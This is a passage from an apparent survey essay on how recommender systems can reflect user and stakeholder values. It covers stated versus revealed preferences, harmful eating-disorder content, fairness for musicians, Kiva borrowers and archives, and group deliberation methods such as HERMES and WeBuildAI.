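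Weights also depend on which values people see in a post. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated the values in 30 posts from a pool of 5,211. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Across the posts, the average correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.201, even though all participants had completed a short training and passed a test.

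That number probably exaggerates the disagreement. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so raters give many zeros, and a one-point difference can change the whole ranking. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the values, including achievement, people who held the value were more likely to see it in a post.

Two users could therefore give caring the same weight and still want different posts, so Epstein and colleagues personalised the scoring as well. They asked each person 25 calibration questions and used the answers to adjust a language model's output. The adjusted predictions correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.334, more strongly than another human's ratings did.

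### What people say about the posts they get

Asking about individual posts avoids some of the trouble with abstract values. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-based timeline and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

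The tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Overall, readers wanted these tweets very slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. So in early 2023, the gap between what Twitter promoted and what its users said they wanted was mostly in political tweets.

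Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so. It contained less anger and partisanship, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, a preference that did not come from the readers' answers. This greatly reduced the hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

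People set different standards when they think about everyone's feed. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje et al., 2023) surveyed 511 people chosen to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought that outrage, negativity and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational posts to spread, but didn't expect them to. Political orientation made little difference. These answers may reflect what respondents want other people to read, rather than what they want to read themselves.

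### Respectable answers and misleading clicks

One objection to all such surveys is that people may ask for accuracy and caring because those answers sound good, then go back to watching quarrels. If so, a feed built on their answers would bore them, and their clicks would be better evidence of what they want.

To reduce this pressure, Kim and colleagues asked 20 young Americans to design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves. Participants still favoured trustworthy and varied posts, balanced against entertaining and relevant ones, and rated the result as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. A weakness of this method is that people may choose more virtuously for others than for themselves. The researchers had also excluded four people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

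The Twitter answers count against the objection. If respondents had only wanted to look respectable, they would probably have said no to tweets attacking their political opponents, but on the whole respondents did not reject those tweets.

A better test is whether people watch what they asked for once they can get it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from reflective ones, which they work out by thinking about their goals over time. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts viewers to reflect on their goals while they scroll. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding them. It then adds and removes videos accordingly.

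In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used the full system, which prompted them to refine their preferences, and the others had to start every adjustment themselves. The prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others almost never did. Videos that users wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feed and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group. So people did watch what they had asked for in this short, small trial, although the prompts may have shaped some of the preferences they were supposed to bring out.

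In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants generally preferred feeds built from an interview, or from settings they had specified by hand, over a standard feed. The interview feeds drew stronger reactions, both positive and negative, so asking people at greater length doesn't guarantee a better feed.

Clicks can mislead too. A viewer may go on to the next video because she loves the series, because she is angry or because autoplay started it. Her behaviour isn't a truer guide to what she wants than her answers are, since someone who eats the crisps may sincerely wish she hadn't. Both are evidence, but they can mislead for different reasons. When they agree, a platform has fairly good grounds to act. When they conflict, treating the clicks as the truth assumes that impulse is what counts, just as Kleinberg and colleagues assume the opposite.

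Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends designing recommenders around people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It treats users' own settings, where people use them, as the best evidence of those preferences. The institute argues that a design is failing users if many of them regret their time on the platform or report losing control of it, and that independent surveys could detect this from outside the platform.

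A question about regret fits the model well. The viewer who watches 14 videos but wanted only ten could say that she would rather have skipped the last four, which would distinguish her from the viewer who was glad of all 14. But regret is also self-reported, so it can come from guilt. And nobody regrets missing a video that the system never showed them, so a dull feed that people closed after two minutes might score very well.

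### When someone asks for what may harm her

Regret is least useful when a person endorses something that is bad for her. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, summarises an article by Stray, Thorburn and Bengani. They argue that watching people's choices shows neither what they want nor what is best for them. Surveys can help show what people want, but that may differ from what is best for them.

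Stray and colleagues consider a hard case in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. But she has said she wants to see them. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to go against her stated wish, and they leave the question open.

Much depends on how she came to want the videos. If she has only lingered on them, removing them does not override a considered request. Lingering matters a great deal on TikTok, where, according to *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a 2026 review, the algorithm does more to determine what people see than the accounts they follow. If she is recovering and has asked not to see dieting videos, removing them respects her choice even when she would watch every one. The decision is harder if she has thought about it and still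 wants them. The two-sided model then gives no reason to refuse her, because her forward-looking side has agreed. The platform would have to argue that the illness has affected her judgement, or that the harm is grave enough to outweigh her choice.

The evidence of harm is suggestive. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025), carried in full by Deccan Chronicle, reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers from the 2023–2024 school year. Posts that focused on and judged bodies, or dealt with disordered eating, made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others.

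Meta's researchers said they couldn't establish which came first, since unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts. Either way, the teenagers who were struggling saw about three times as much of this content as other teenagers. Meta says that since July 2025 it has halved the age-restricted content it shows to teenagers on Instagram. Research on TikTok also has trouble establishing cause. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, another 2026 review, reports that the most common method is to analyse what the videos contain, which can't show how they affect viewers.

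Removing everything about eating disorders would also cut off a source of connection for people who have them. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced disordered eating. They note that TikTok can help young people with such illnesses feel less alone by connecting them with others, but that its algorithm may also draw them into spirals of harmful videos.

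A platform would also misjudge some users. Suppose 300 of its 10,000 users have an eating disorder, and its system identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other users. It would flag 270 people correctly and 485 wrongly, so almost two-thirds of the people it protected would not have the illness. It would also have made a guess about the health of all 10,000. Identifying the posts would be difficult too. In Meta's study, the existing tools, which look for rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content.

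With an error rate like that, a mild measure is easier to justify than a severe one. A platform could stop recommending dieting videos to everyone it flags but still let them search for such videos, so that a wrongly flagged runner loses little. It can also promote helpful content instead of restricting anything. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a video platform raised the ranking scores of clips reminding people to sleep, which made the clips more likely to appear without forcing anyone to see them. The platform promoted this as care for users' wellbeing, but it also had a commercial reason, since people who lose too much sleep may eventually stop using the service.

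The case for going further is stronger for a fifteen-year-old, because her judgement is still developing and the harm can last. An adult who has clearly said more than once that she wants the videos has a better claim to them, even if her doctor would disagree.

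## Fairness and visibility for those whose work is recommended

When a platform stops recommending dieting videos to some viewers, the people who make those videos lose part of their audience. A running coach whose clips the system misclassifies as dieting advice also loses viewers, and probably never learns why. Every choice about what to show users therefore affects whose work gets seen. Item providers and users both want these choices to be fair, but they mean different things by "fair".

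### What people mean by fair

| Conception | Who has the claim | What it would ask of a music service |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of users | Listeners | Recommendations that suit women as well as they suit men, at the same price for everyone |
| Equal exposure | Songs, or the artists behind them | The same number of recommendations for each |
| Exposure by merit or need | Artists whose work is good, or who have hardly any audience | More recommendations for better music, or extra help for unknown artists |
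| Freedom from exploitation | Anyone with little bargaining power | No need to buy visibility or accept poor terms for lack of an alternative |

Some users of the Chinese local-services platform suspected that they paid more than others, and they wanted equal treatment. Research on item providers mostly concerns exposure. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adds up the exposure of all a provider's items across all users' lists, accounting for each item's position. Its default target is an equal chance of exposure for every provider. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) describes other targets: exposure in proportion to an indicator of merit, parity between groups of providers, and priority for the worst-off providers. A recommender can meet one of these targets without meeting the others.

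Suppose a service has one free place in each of 100 listeners' playlists, and three artists could fill it. The figures are invented:

| Artist | Songs | Listeners who save a song after hearing it | Places if every song gets the same number | Places in proportion to the saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Ben | 6 | 15% | 30 | 30 |
| Cleo | 2 | 25% | 10 | 50 |

Equal exposure gives each of the 20 songs five places. Under the merit rule, each percentage point of the saving rate is worth two places. Ben gets 30 places under both rules, but switching from equal exposure to merit moves 40 places from Ana to Cleo, so no division can satisfy both rules. If exposure were equal for each artist instead of each song, each artist would get about 33 places.

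The choice also affects listeners, who would save 13 songs on average under equal exposure and 19 under the merit rule. A service that ranked only by relevance would give all 100 places to Cleo, and listeners would save 25. Giving the other two artists any exposure therefore means that listeners save fewer songs, even under the merit rule.

Merit is also hard to measure, because people can't save a song they have never heard. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to give creators of good content a fair chance of an audience. In simulations, a system that compared new items in pairs, in a set order, was much more likely to produce a fair outcome, without reducing user satisfaction. This method helped less on platforms where earlier recommendations had favoured some creators.

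A rule based on need has a different weakness. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators: one whose work appeals widely, one whose work a small group loves, and one whose work is poor. Creators who get too little exposure tend to leave. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum amount of exposure would keep the niche creator on the platform, but the system would also have to recommend the one whose work is poor. To avoid that, somebody has to decide whose work is good enough to deserve the minimum.

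Fair exposure does not guarantee fair pay, because the same recommendations can lead to different payments depending on how a streaming service divides its revenue. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) reports that services commonly pass on about 70% of subscription revenue to artists, and it compares two ways of dividing that money. Suppose two listeners pay €10 each, leaving €14 for the artists, and one plays Ana 90 times while the other plays Cleo 10 times. The pro-rata method divides the pool by total streams, so Ana gets €12.60 and Cleo gets €1.40. The user-centric method divides each listener's money among the artists that listener played, so Ana and Cleo get €7 each.

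### What musicians ask for

In *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, between December 2019 and March 2020. The musicians had built their careers in Spain, Uruguay and Cuba. Some were known internationally and others only at home.

All nine musicians thought it crucial for platforms to recommend less popular music. One said that the system doesn't recommend tracks few people have played, so those tracks remain little played until someone pays for promotion. Most wanted to know how the recommender worked and to have a say in which of their songs it promoted. One objected to an automatic "radio" that played his band alongside groups he rejected ideologically, a complaint that no rule about the amount of exposure would address.

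They disagreed about whether artists with more songs should appear more often, the issue that separates Ana from Cleo. Three thought they should, four disagreed and two were undecided. Three wanted quotas for local music, while five others wanted platforms to promote it but weren't sure quotas were the right way.

Ferraro and colleagues report that all nine artists supported promoting women until there was a gender balance, and that they raised the subject in answer to an open question that didn't mention gender. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because one of the guiding questions mentions gender as an example of something a system might try to change, and the count of coded passages shows none about gender balance for one of the nine. The artists also agreed that platforms shouldn't influence people's taste in musical styles. One of them reconciled the two views by pointing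 out that a listener's enjoyment depends on many things other than the singer's gender, so a platform could recommend equal numbers of men and women within the styles the listener already likes.

In *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) asked 17 musicians in the Netherlands similar questions, in 14 interviews between January and March 2022. These musicians also wanted more exposure for less popular work and more control over their own. On gender, however, nine wanted platforms to promote women and non-binary artists, six opposed selecting by gender, and two were undecided. Seven wanted recommendations to favour local music more, five preferred a global approach, and five were undecided.

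The contrast with the earlier interviews may come from differences in country, sample or question wording, since Dinnissen and Bauer asked directly about promoting artists from minorities. Some of the objections were also practical. A metal musician said that listeners can't always hear a singer's gender in her genre, so a system that inferred it from the sound would get it wrong.

Several Dutch musicians cared more about playlists compiled by human editors than about the algorithm. A place on certain playlists could bring thousands of plays, sometimes in a day, and the algorithm would then recommend the song as well. But artists found the editors almost impossible to reach, and some thought record labels had better access. A platform could therefore make its algorithm fairer without changing one of the main ways artists reach an audience.

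In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) take up the demand for transparency. They train a simpler model to imitate how a recommender distributes exposure across all its users, then estimate how much each feature of an item contributes to its exposure. In tests on two datasets, the simpler model closely imitated all three recommenders, but the features that mattered most varied between recommenders and domains, so general advice to artists on how to get noticed may be wrong for a particular service. Explanations also don't give artists any control. Platforms have a reason to withhold explanations too, since, as Burke and colleagues note, providers might misrepresent their items to gain an advantage.

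### Who gets a loan

Kiva, a US non-profit lending platform, recommends loan requests to members of the public. They lend as little as $25 to people with poor access to finance, usually through a local lending partner. By early 2026 Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers. The lenders are the recommender's users, and the borrowers correspond to item providers.

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries. They sorted the employees' ideas of fairness into four "logics" taken from ethical theory:

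| Logic | What is fair | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Doing the most good, or losing the least money | Borrowers if the aim is impact, lenders if it is low risk, and Kiva in both cases |
| Contract | Equal opportunity, especially for people whom finance excludes | Borrowers |
| Character | Letting lenders judge who deserves a loan | Lenders |
| Duty | Keeping to the right rules | Depends on the rules |

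Employees disagreed most clearly about risk. Loans that change a borrower's life often go to people who may struggle to repay, so recommending them can cost lenders money. One employee disagreed that these goals conflict, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. If lenders always relend and each loan is either repaid in full or lost, $25 will fund 20 loans on average at a 95% repayment rate, but only 10 at 90%. Each riskier loan would then have to do twice as much good for the total benefit to be equal. By this reasoning, low-risk lending can help borrowers as a group, though not the person whose application looks too risky.

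Equal opportunity was also hard to define. Women have less access to finance worldwide, and historically about 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to them. On Kiva's site, however, women are much more likely than men to get funding, because many lenders prefer them. An employee could therefore cite equal opportunity as a reason to promote women's requests, to correct for worldwide disadvantage, or men's requests, to equalize chances on the site.

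Lenders had other preferences that worried staff. Some wouldn't lend to a beauty salon because it didn't seem important, and staff thought that borrowers who smiled in their photographs had an advantage. But if Kiva pushed lenders too hard towards neglected borrowers, some might leave and take their money with them.

One employee raised the risk of exploitation in the interviews, fearing that recommending loans purely by repayment record could favour lending partners that charge high interest, which can hurt vulnerable borrowers. A recommender could give every borrower equal exposure and still direct money to expensive loans.

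In a second study at Kiva, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine employees between December 2024 and June 2025. Besides outcomes such as who gets the money, participants cared about how decisions are made and whether the site portrays borrowers with dignity. One suggested rotating loans through the best places on the site, as a farmers' market moves its vendors between stalls. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders which loans were fair, and preferred to give lenders good filters.

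Participants in each workshop chose three indicators of fairness. The most popular were the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete, and lender conversion, which one participant described as getting people to support loans. Like retention, conversion also benefits the platform. Participants argued that more lending means more money for borrowers. That is plausible, but conversion could rise while the same unpopular borrowers remained unfunded.

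Neither study reports results from borrowers or lenders. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues cite privacy, language and logistics as obstacles. The studies therefore show how staff weigh borrowers' interests, and borrowers might have objections that nobody at Kiva has thought of.

### Medieval charters

In the archive study, people from every position spoke for themselves. Monasterium.net hosts more than 685,000 documents, mainly medieval charters, from many archives. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, selected 25 experts with connections to the site from more than 70 candidates. In March 2025 they held five one-hour focus groups, with five people in each:

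- **Upstream:** archivists, curators and librarians
- **Provider:** managers, specialists and researchers on the side that supplies the digitised collections
- **System:** developers, directors and specialists
- **Consumer:** researchers, educators and students
- **Downstream:** publishers, editors and technologists

The discussions covered three themes the team had identified in earlier work: visibility and representation, adaptation to users' expertise, and transparency and trust. The moderators also used provocative statements, such as the claim that nobody needs to know why something is recommended as long as it is relevant.

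Participants disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or to highlight the best documents. One archivist had never seen the site as a competition between archives. Another said that equal representation leads to the most beautiful unexpected finds, so treating collections equally could also serve users.

Participants in all groups strongly rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. A document that nobody has looked at for 150 years may be exactly what a historian wants. But one participant from the system group thought that popular documents could help newcomers find their way around. Equal exposure today wouldn't undo the effects of older choices. A participant from the provider group warned that recommendations could perpetuate the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries, whose work shaped which documents have good descriptions.

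The archivists disagreed about expertise. One thought a simpler first screen would not reduce accuracy, while another stressed that the site was for scholarly work. Transparency, in the form of explanations for recommendations, had broad support, especially among consumers and downstream users, who worried about scholarly credibility. Views on control differed more. One researcher would gladly give feedback if the system visibly learned from it, while the system group preferred explicit settings. Researchers disagreed about surprise. One wanted only charters with specific features, and another wanted recommendations that challenged her assumptions.

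Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues found that the values people stressed depended on the stage of research they were talking about:

| Stage | What people stressed | What the researchers propose to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unexpected finds, bias in what is visible | Whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path, and how evenly it covers archives, periods and types of document |
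| Interaction | Relevance, control, adaptation to expertise | Fit with a changing task, and whether users' controls improve the results |
| Integration | Links between documents, the wider research question | Relevance adjusted for the quality of catalogue records, and help in finding connections |
| Impact | Credit and lasting use | Use of recommended documents in publications and teaching, and balance between stakeholders |

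A historian could therefore rank variety highest in the first week of a project and relevance highest a month later. Her answer to a survey that asked for a single ranking might depend on when she took it.

Participants described their work in phases, but the researchers created the four stages while analysing the transcripts. Role and stage are also hard to separate, because archivists supplied much of the material on discovery and developers much of the material on interaction. Researchers would have to ask the same people about every stage to separate the two. The sample contained hardly any non-experts, several participants had more than one role, and nobody has yet tested the proposed measures on the site.

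### Different values, or a different position?

An artist who wants more exposure and a listener who wants better songs may have different values, or they may care about the same things but notice different failures. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) describes five values for an independent music service from several points of view. For listeners, equity means the same chance to discover interesting music, and for artists it means the same chance of being recommended, whatever their popularity. This example shows how one value can lead to different demands, but it doesn't show that real listeners and artists share that value.

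Some of the interviews suggest that musicians and listeners consider each other's interests. In ten of the 14 Dutch interviews, musicians said that platforms should take account of different types of listener. *Perceptions of Fairness in Music Streaming*, an undated summary by Holm and Sørensen from a European research project, reports on interviews with 36 streaming users. Many defined fairness by what happens to artists. One compared the business to a cake and thought that whoever makes it should get the biggest part. Others suspected that money buys visibility and wanted platforms to label paid promotion. But the interviewees had agreed to donate their listening histories to a project about fairness, so they may care more about artists than most listeners do.

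People's views of fairness also depend on their own position. Ferraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, even when the researchers had told them it was heavily biased. Among the Dutch musicians, six of the eight women and non-binary participants supported promoting artists like themselves, compared with three of the nine men. Self-interest could explain this difference, but so could experience, since people who have been overlooked know more about how it happens.

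The two Kiva studies differ on how closely ideas of fairness follow a person's role. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues write that employees' ideas of fairness typically correspond to the people they work with most closely. Smith and colleagues tried to sort their interviews by stakeholder but gave up because ideas of fairness matched stakeholder groups too loosely. Musicians also disagreed with one another about whether catalogue size should count. Perhaps those with many albums favoured counting them, but the paper reports the number of albums only as a range for the whole group, so readers can't check.

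A study could separate the effects of values and position by asking artists and listeners to divide the 100 places before they know whether they will be Ana, Ben, Cleo or a listener. If the two groups agree at first and diverge only after learning their roles, position explains the gap. If they disagree even before learning their roles, they probably differ in their values or in what they believe about the music business. A few questions about pay and promotion would help distinguish those two explanations.

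Researchers could also study people who both receive recommendations and are recommended to others. *Recommend Me?* (2024) reports on four focus groups in which content creators and dating-app users helped design measures of fairness. A dating-app user is in both positions, so she could judge the same rule from each side. The questionnaire for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) comes close to this by asking users whether recommendations are equally accurate for different groups of people and whether platforms promote those groups' content fairly.

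Any such test should require listeners to give something up, since they can say that artists deserve a bigger share without sacrificing anything. Researchers could offer them a choice between playlists of only Cleo's songs, from which 100 listeners would save 25, and the merit division, from which they would save 19. Listeners who chose the merit division would be giving up some relevance so that Ana and Ben could be heard.

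## What group discussion changes

Most participants in these studies answered alone or among people in the same position. An artist who wants equal exposure might answer differently after hearing a listener say she has half an hour a day for music, and the listener might change her answer after hearing how long it takes an unknown singer to find an audience. Burke and colleagues think researchers who study values in recommenders could learn from theories of deliberative democracy, which deal with how people reason together when some have more power than others. Deliberation means discussion in which participants exchange reasons before they judge. People often say afterwards that deliberation was worthwhile, but they could mean several things by that.

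### Four possible effects

Suppose an artist and a listener spend an evening discussing how a music service should fill its playlists. Any of these could happen:

| What changes | In the example | How a researcher could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The order of priorities | The listener moves fairness above relevance | Both rank the same values in private, before and after |
| The meaning of a value | She used to think of fairness as paying the same price as other people, and now includes artists' exposure | Both judge the same list of cases as fair or unfair, before and after |
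| Knowledge of the other person's reasons | She can explain why the artist wants a guaranteed minimum of exposure, and still opposes it | Each predicts the other's answers, and the researcher checks the predictions |
| Agreement on what the dispute is about | Both say they disagree about how many liked songs a listener should give up for unknown artists | Each writes down separately what they disagree about, before and after |

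A change in what someone means by a value can easily look like a change in her priorities. If a listener moves fairness from third place to first only because she now takes the word to cover more, her ranking has changed, but she may not care more about anything than she did before.

Agreement on what a dispute is about is called meta-agreement or meta-consensus. Pigmans (2020), in *Value Deliberation*, describes it as a state in which everyone recognises that certain values matter, however each person would order them. This can be useful even if nobody gives up their first choice. Recall the three equal groups whose majority votes went round in a circle:

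| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | Relevance, diversity, wellbeing | Relevance, diversity, wellbeing |
| B | Wellbeing, relevance, diversity | Wellbeing, diversity, relevance |
| C | Diversity, wellbeing, relevance | Diversity, wellbeing, relevance |

Between the two votes, the groups agree that the options lie along a line. Relevance (giving people what they already like) is at one end, wellbeing (looking after them) is at the other, and diversity is in between. Group B still ranks wellbeing first but now ranks diversity second, because it is nearer to wellbeing than relevance is. Diversity then beats each of the other options by two groups to one, so the cycle is gone. In 2003, the political scientists John Dryzek and Christian List proposed testing for meta-consensus by checking whether a group's rankings fit along such a line.

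Measuring before and after isn't enough to credit the discussion, because people also change their answers for other reasons. Take 300 listeners, whom a researcher assigns at random to three groups of 100. The figures are invented:

| Between the two rankings, they | Put wellbeing first before | Put wellbeing first after |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 33 |
| Read a page about sleep and late-night listening | 30 | 42 |
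| Read the same page and discuss it | 30 | 45 |

In the third group, 15 people in 100 changed their answers, but reading the page and answering twice account for 12 of them. That leaves three for the discussion, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of this size. Without the other groups, discussion would appear to account for all 15.

### Three workshops that never met

The project closest to this subject is HERMES, which ran for two years from July 2024 at KInIT, a Slovak research institute, with a partner company in online retail. *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (Kompan, 2026) describes how the team first listed everyone the shop's recommender might affect. The team then sorted them into four categories by how strongly the system could affect their values and how much influence they had over its design. Some categories got priority in recruiting,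 to include people with a lot at stake and little say.

Participants then rated 31 values from the list by Stray and colleagues on a five-point scale. The researchers combined each group's ratings into a top ten. Participants did not have to place one value above another, although the project calls this a value-ranking questionnaire. A value in eleventh place may have missed the list by very little.

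The team used these lists to write scenarios in which several values conflicted, and discussed them in three-hour workshops, one each for industry representatives, external stakeholders and technical collaborators. Each workshop began with a short introduction to AI ethics and value-sensitive design. The researchers recorded the sessions and used what people said to identify values, the norms those values suggested, the design requirements that followed from the norms, and technical solutions the shop could build to meet them.

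KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a summary by the research team, describes the differences between the groups:

| Group | What its members emphasised |
|---|---|
| Business | The organisation's goals, efficient operation |
| External | Users' wellbeing, effects on society, ethical safeguards |
| Developers | Transparency, accuracy, explainability |

The summary mentions both shared priorities and differences but omits the top-ten lists and the number of participants. The team has submitted a full paper to *Expert Systems With Applications*. Developers favoured values they could implement technically and often struggled with broader social concerns. The Chinese engineers of 2021 had similarly put off work on novelty because they had no good way to measure it.

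These differences aren't evidence that the groups persuaded one another, because the industry representatives never heard the external participants' reasons. Participants also completed the questionnaire before the workshops, and Kompan describes no second round, so the ratings would not reflect it if a manager came to care more about users' wellbeing during a workshop. The focus groups on the digital archive also kept each kind of stakeholder apart, and the Partnership on AI discussions also came after the members had rated the values.

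Holding separate workshops may have made the groups' views look further apart than they were. Pigmans cites work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how discussion can reinforce people's existing views. A manager could become more worried about sales after three hours with colleagues who share that worry.

Separate workshops still make sense, because a customer may speak more freely about manipulation when the company's managers aren't listening. The HERMES team could have kept that advantage and learned more by having everyone repeat the questionnaire at the end and guess the other groups' top tens.

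The project produced a checklist of 23 requirements, which Kompan reports validating with all the stakeholders in the workshops. A recommender should, for instance, let people turn off personalisation permanently, avoid paid content that conflicts with users' interests, and ask users to confirm a newly detected interest. The list is unranked, so each group could accept it without changing its priorities. It also leaves some conflicts unresolved. For example, it includes both an incognito mode and statistics that show whether the system disadvantages some stakeholders, which is harder to check for people who browse anonymously.

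Kompan applied the checklist to two real services, Booking.com and the Slovak bookseller Martinus. Booking.com met six requirements and failed eight, and Martinus met five and failed eleven. The other requirements have no yes-or-no answer, and some features can't be judged without inside knowledge of the platform.

### Comparing models instead of arguments

People can also learn about one another's priorities without a debate. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food from shops and caterers. Staff chose a charity for each donation, and a volunteer drove it there. Twenty per cent of the charities were receiving 70% of the donations. The researchers built a system that suggests 12 charities for each donation and leaves the final choice to staff, so it works like a recommender whose items are charities.

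The main conflict was between equity (food for the charities that need it most) and efficiency (short drives). Staff, charities, volunteers and donors took part, and between them they produced 23 models of how to choose. Fifteen participants completed every individual stage:

1. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in travel time, poverty rate, the date of their last donation and other factors. A program estimated how much weight the person gave each factor.
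2. Each then wrote an explicit scoring rule, such as so many points for a high poverty rate. Thirteen also answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the first model.
3. The researchers showed each person both models as graphs, without revealing which was which, along with cases where the two disagreed. Ten people chose the model the program had learned, and five chose their own rule.
4. Participants compared their model with the average model of each stakeholder group and tried out the finished system.

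For every donation, all 23 models rank the available charities, and the system totals the points each charity earns for its place in each ranking, using the points method described earlier. A model's influence depends partly on the role of the person it represents. All but one of the participants who were asked thought it should, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share was divided evenly among its models. With three staff models and six donor models, each staff model had about eight times the influence of each donor model.

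Some participants changed their minds before they had seen anybody else's views. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter. If she had decided this after a group meeting, people might have wrongly credited the group.

Priorities also depended on the method used to elicit them. When one staff member compared pairs of charities, she thought of her daily work and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but the rule she wrote favoured equity. She chose the model based on her comparisons because travel time and the last donation seemed most important to her in practice. If she had used one method before a discussion and the other afterwards, a researcher could have mistaken this difference for persuasion.

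The clearest effect of seeing other people's models was learning what those people wanted. According to *WeBuildAI*, staff commonly assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but others gave the charities' needs just as much weight. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing mainly from the volunteers who minded long drives. The researchers could compare her assumption with the volunteers' models, which is better evidence than her saying that she understood them better.

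Participants also showed signs of meta-agreement. Every model included both equity and efficiency, and people differed mostly over how to balance them. Eight participants found it reassuring that others shared these principles. But the individual models already contained the principles, so comparing them only revealed existing agreement.

Learning more about others could reduce trust as well as increase sympathy. One volunteer saw that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less because she inferred that its principles differed from hers. By contrast, eight participants became more sympathetic to the organisation, in some cases because they learned how hard the choices were.

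Very little of this was group discussion. Five people attended a one-hour workshop, mostly about how to combine the models, and the rest took place in individual sessions. There was also no comparison group. In a test on 1,760 past donations, the combined model spread food more evenly than staff had and cut the median drive from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But the model considered every eligible charity, while busy staff tended to remember the ones they had used recently, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the participants' values.

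### Ranking before and after

Pigmans measured people's preferences before and after a discussion. Her subject was water policy, but her method could be used for a recommender. Participants start with four or five possible solutions, including doing nothing, list arguments for and against each, and rank the solutions privately. Then they name the values they think are relevant to each solution and explain to one another why those values matter to them. Finally, they rank the solutions again and discuss what changed.

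Participants rank solutions rather than values, so a change in the second ranking could mean that someone's values have shifted, or that she has the same values but has changed her mind about how the solutions relate to them.

Pigmans tried the method in two workshops in spring 2017. At a water research institute, six people discussed sinking land. At a regional water authority, ten discussed medicines that end up in rivers and streams.

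| | Sinking land | Medicines in water |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | All six | All but one |
| Changed their first choice | One | Six of the nine whose rankings she reports |
| Group's overall order | Stayed the same | Changed, with a new first choice |
| Reported new insights | Five of six | Eight of ten |

In the workshop on medicines, participants' rankings differed more after the discussion than before. Pigmans doesn't see this as a failure, because an early discussion can bring out differences that people hadn't noticed. One participant first answered from the water authority's point of view and then from society's. This participant's values may have stayed the same while only the role changed.

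A much larger trial followed in July 2017 at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam, where residents discussed how to keep the city stable after terrorist attacks elsewhere in Europe. Pigmans obtained complete rankings from 61 groups of three to nine people, each with its own question and four solutions. For each group she found the ranking closest to those of all its members, and then measured how close the members were to it on average. If nobody ranks two solutions equally, the measure for one person is

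closeness = 1 − 2 × (pairs of solutions in a different order) / 6

since four solutions make six pairs. A person whose ranking is identical to the group's scores 1, and someone who has one pair the other way round scores 0.67.

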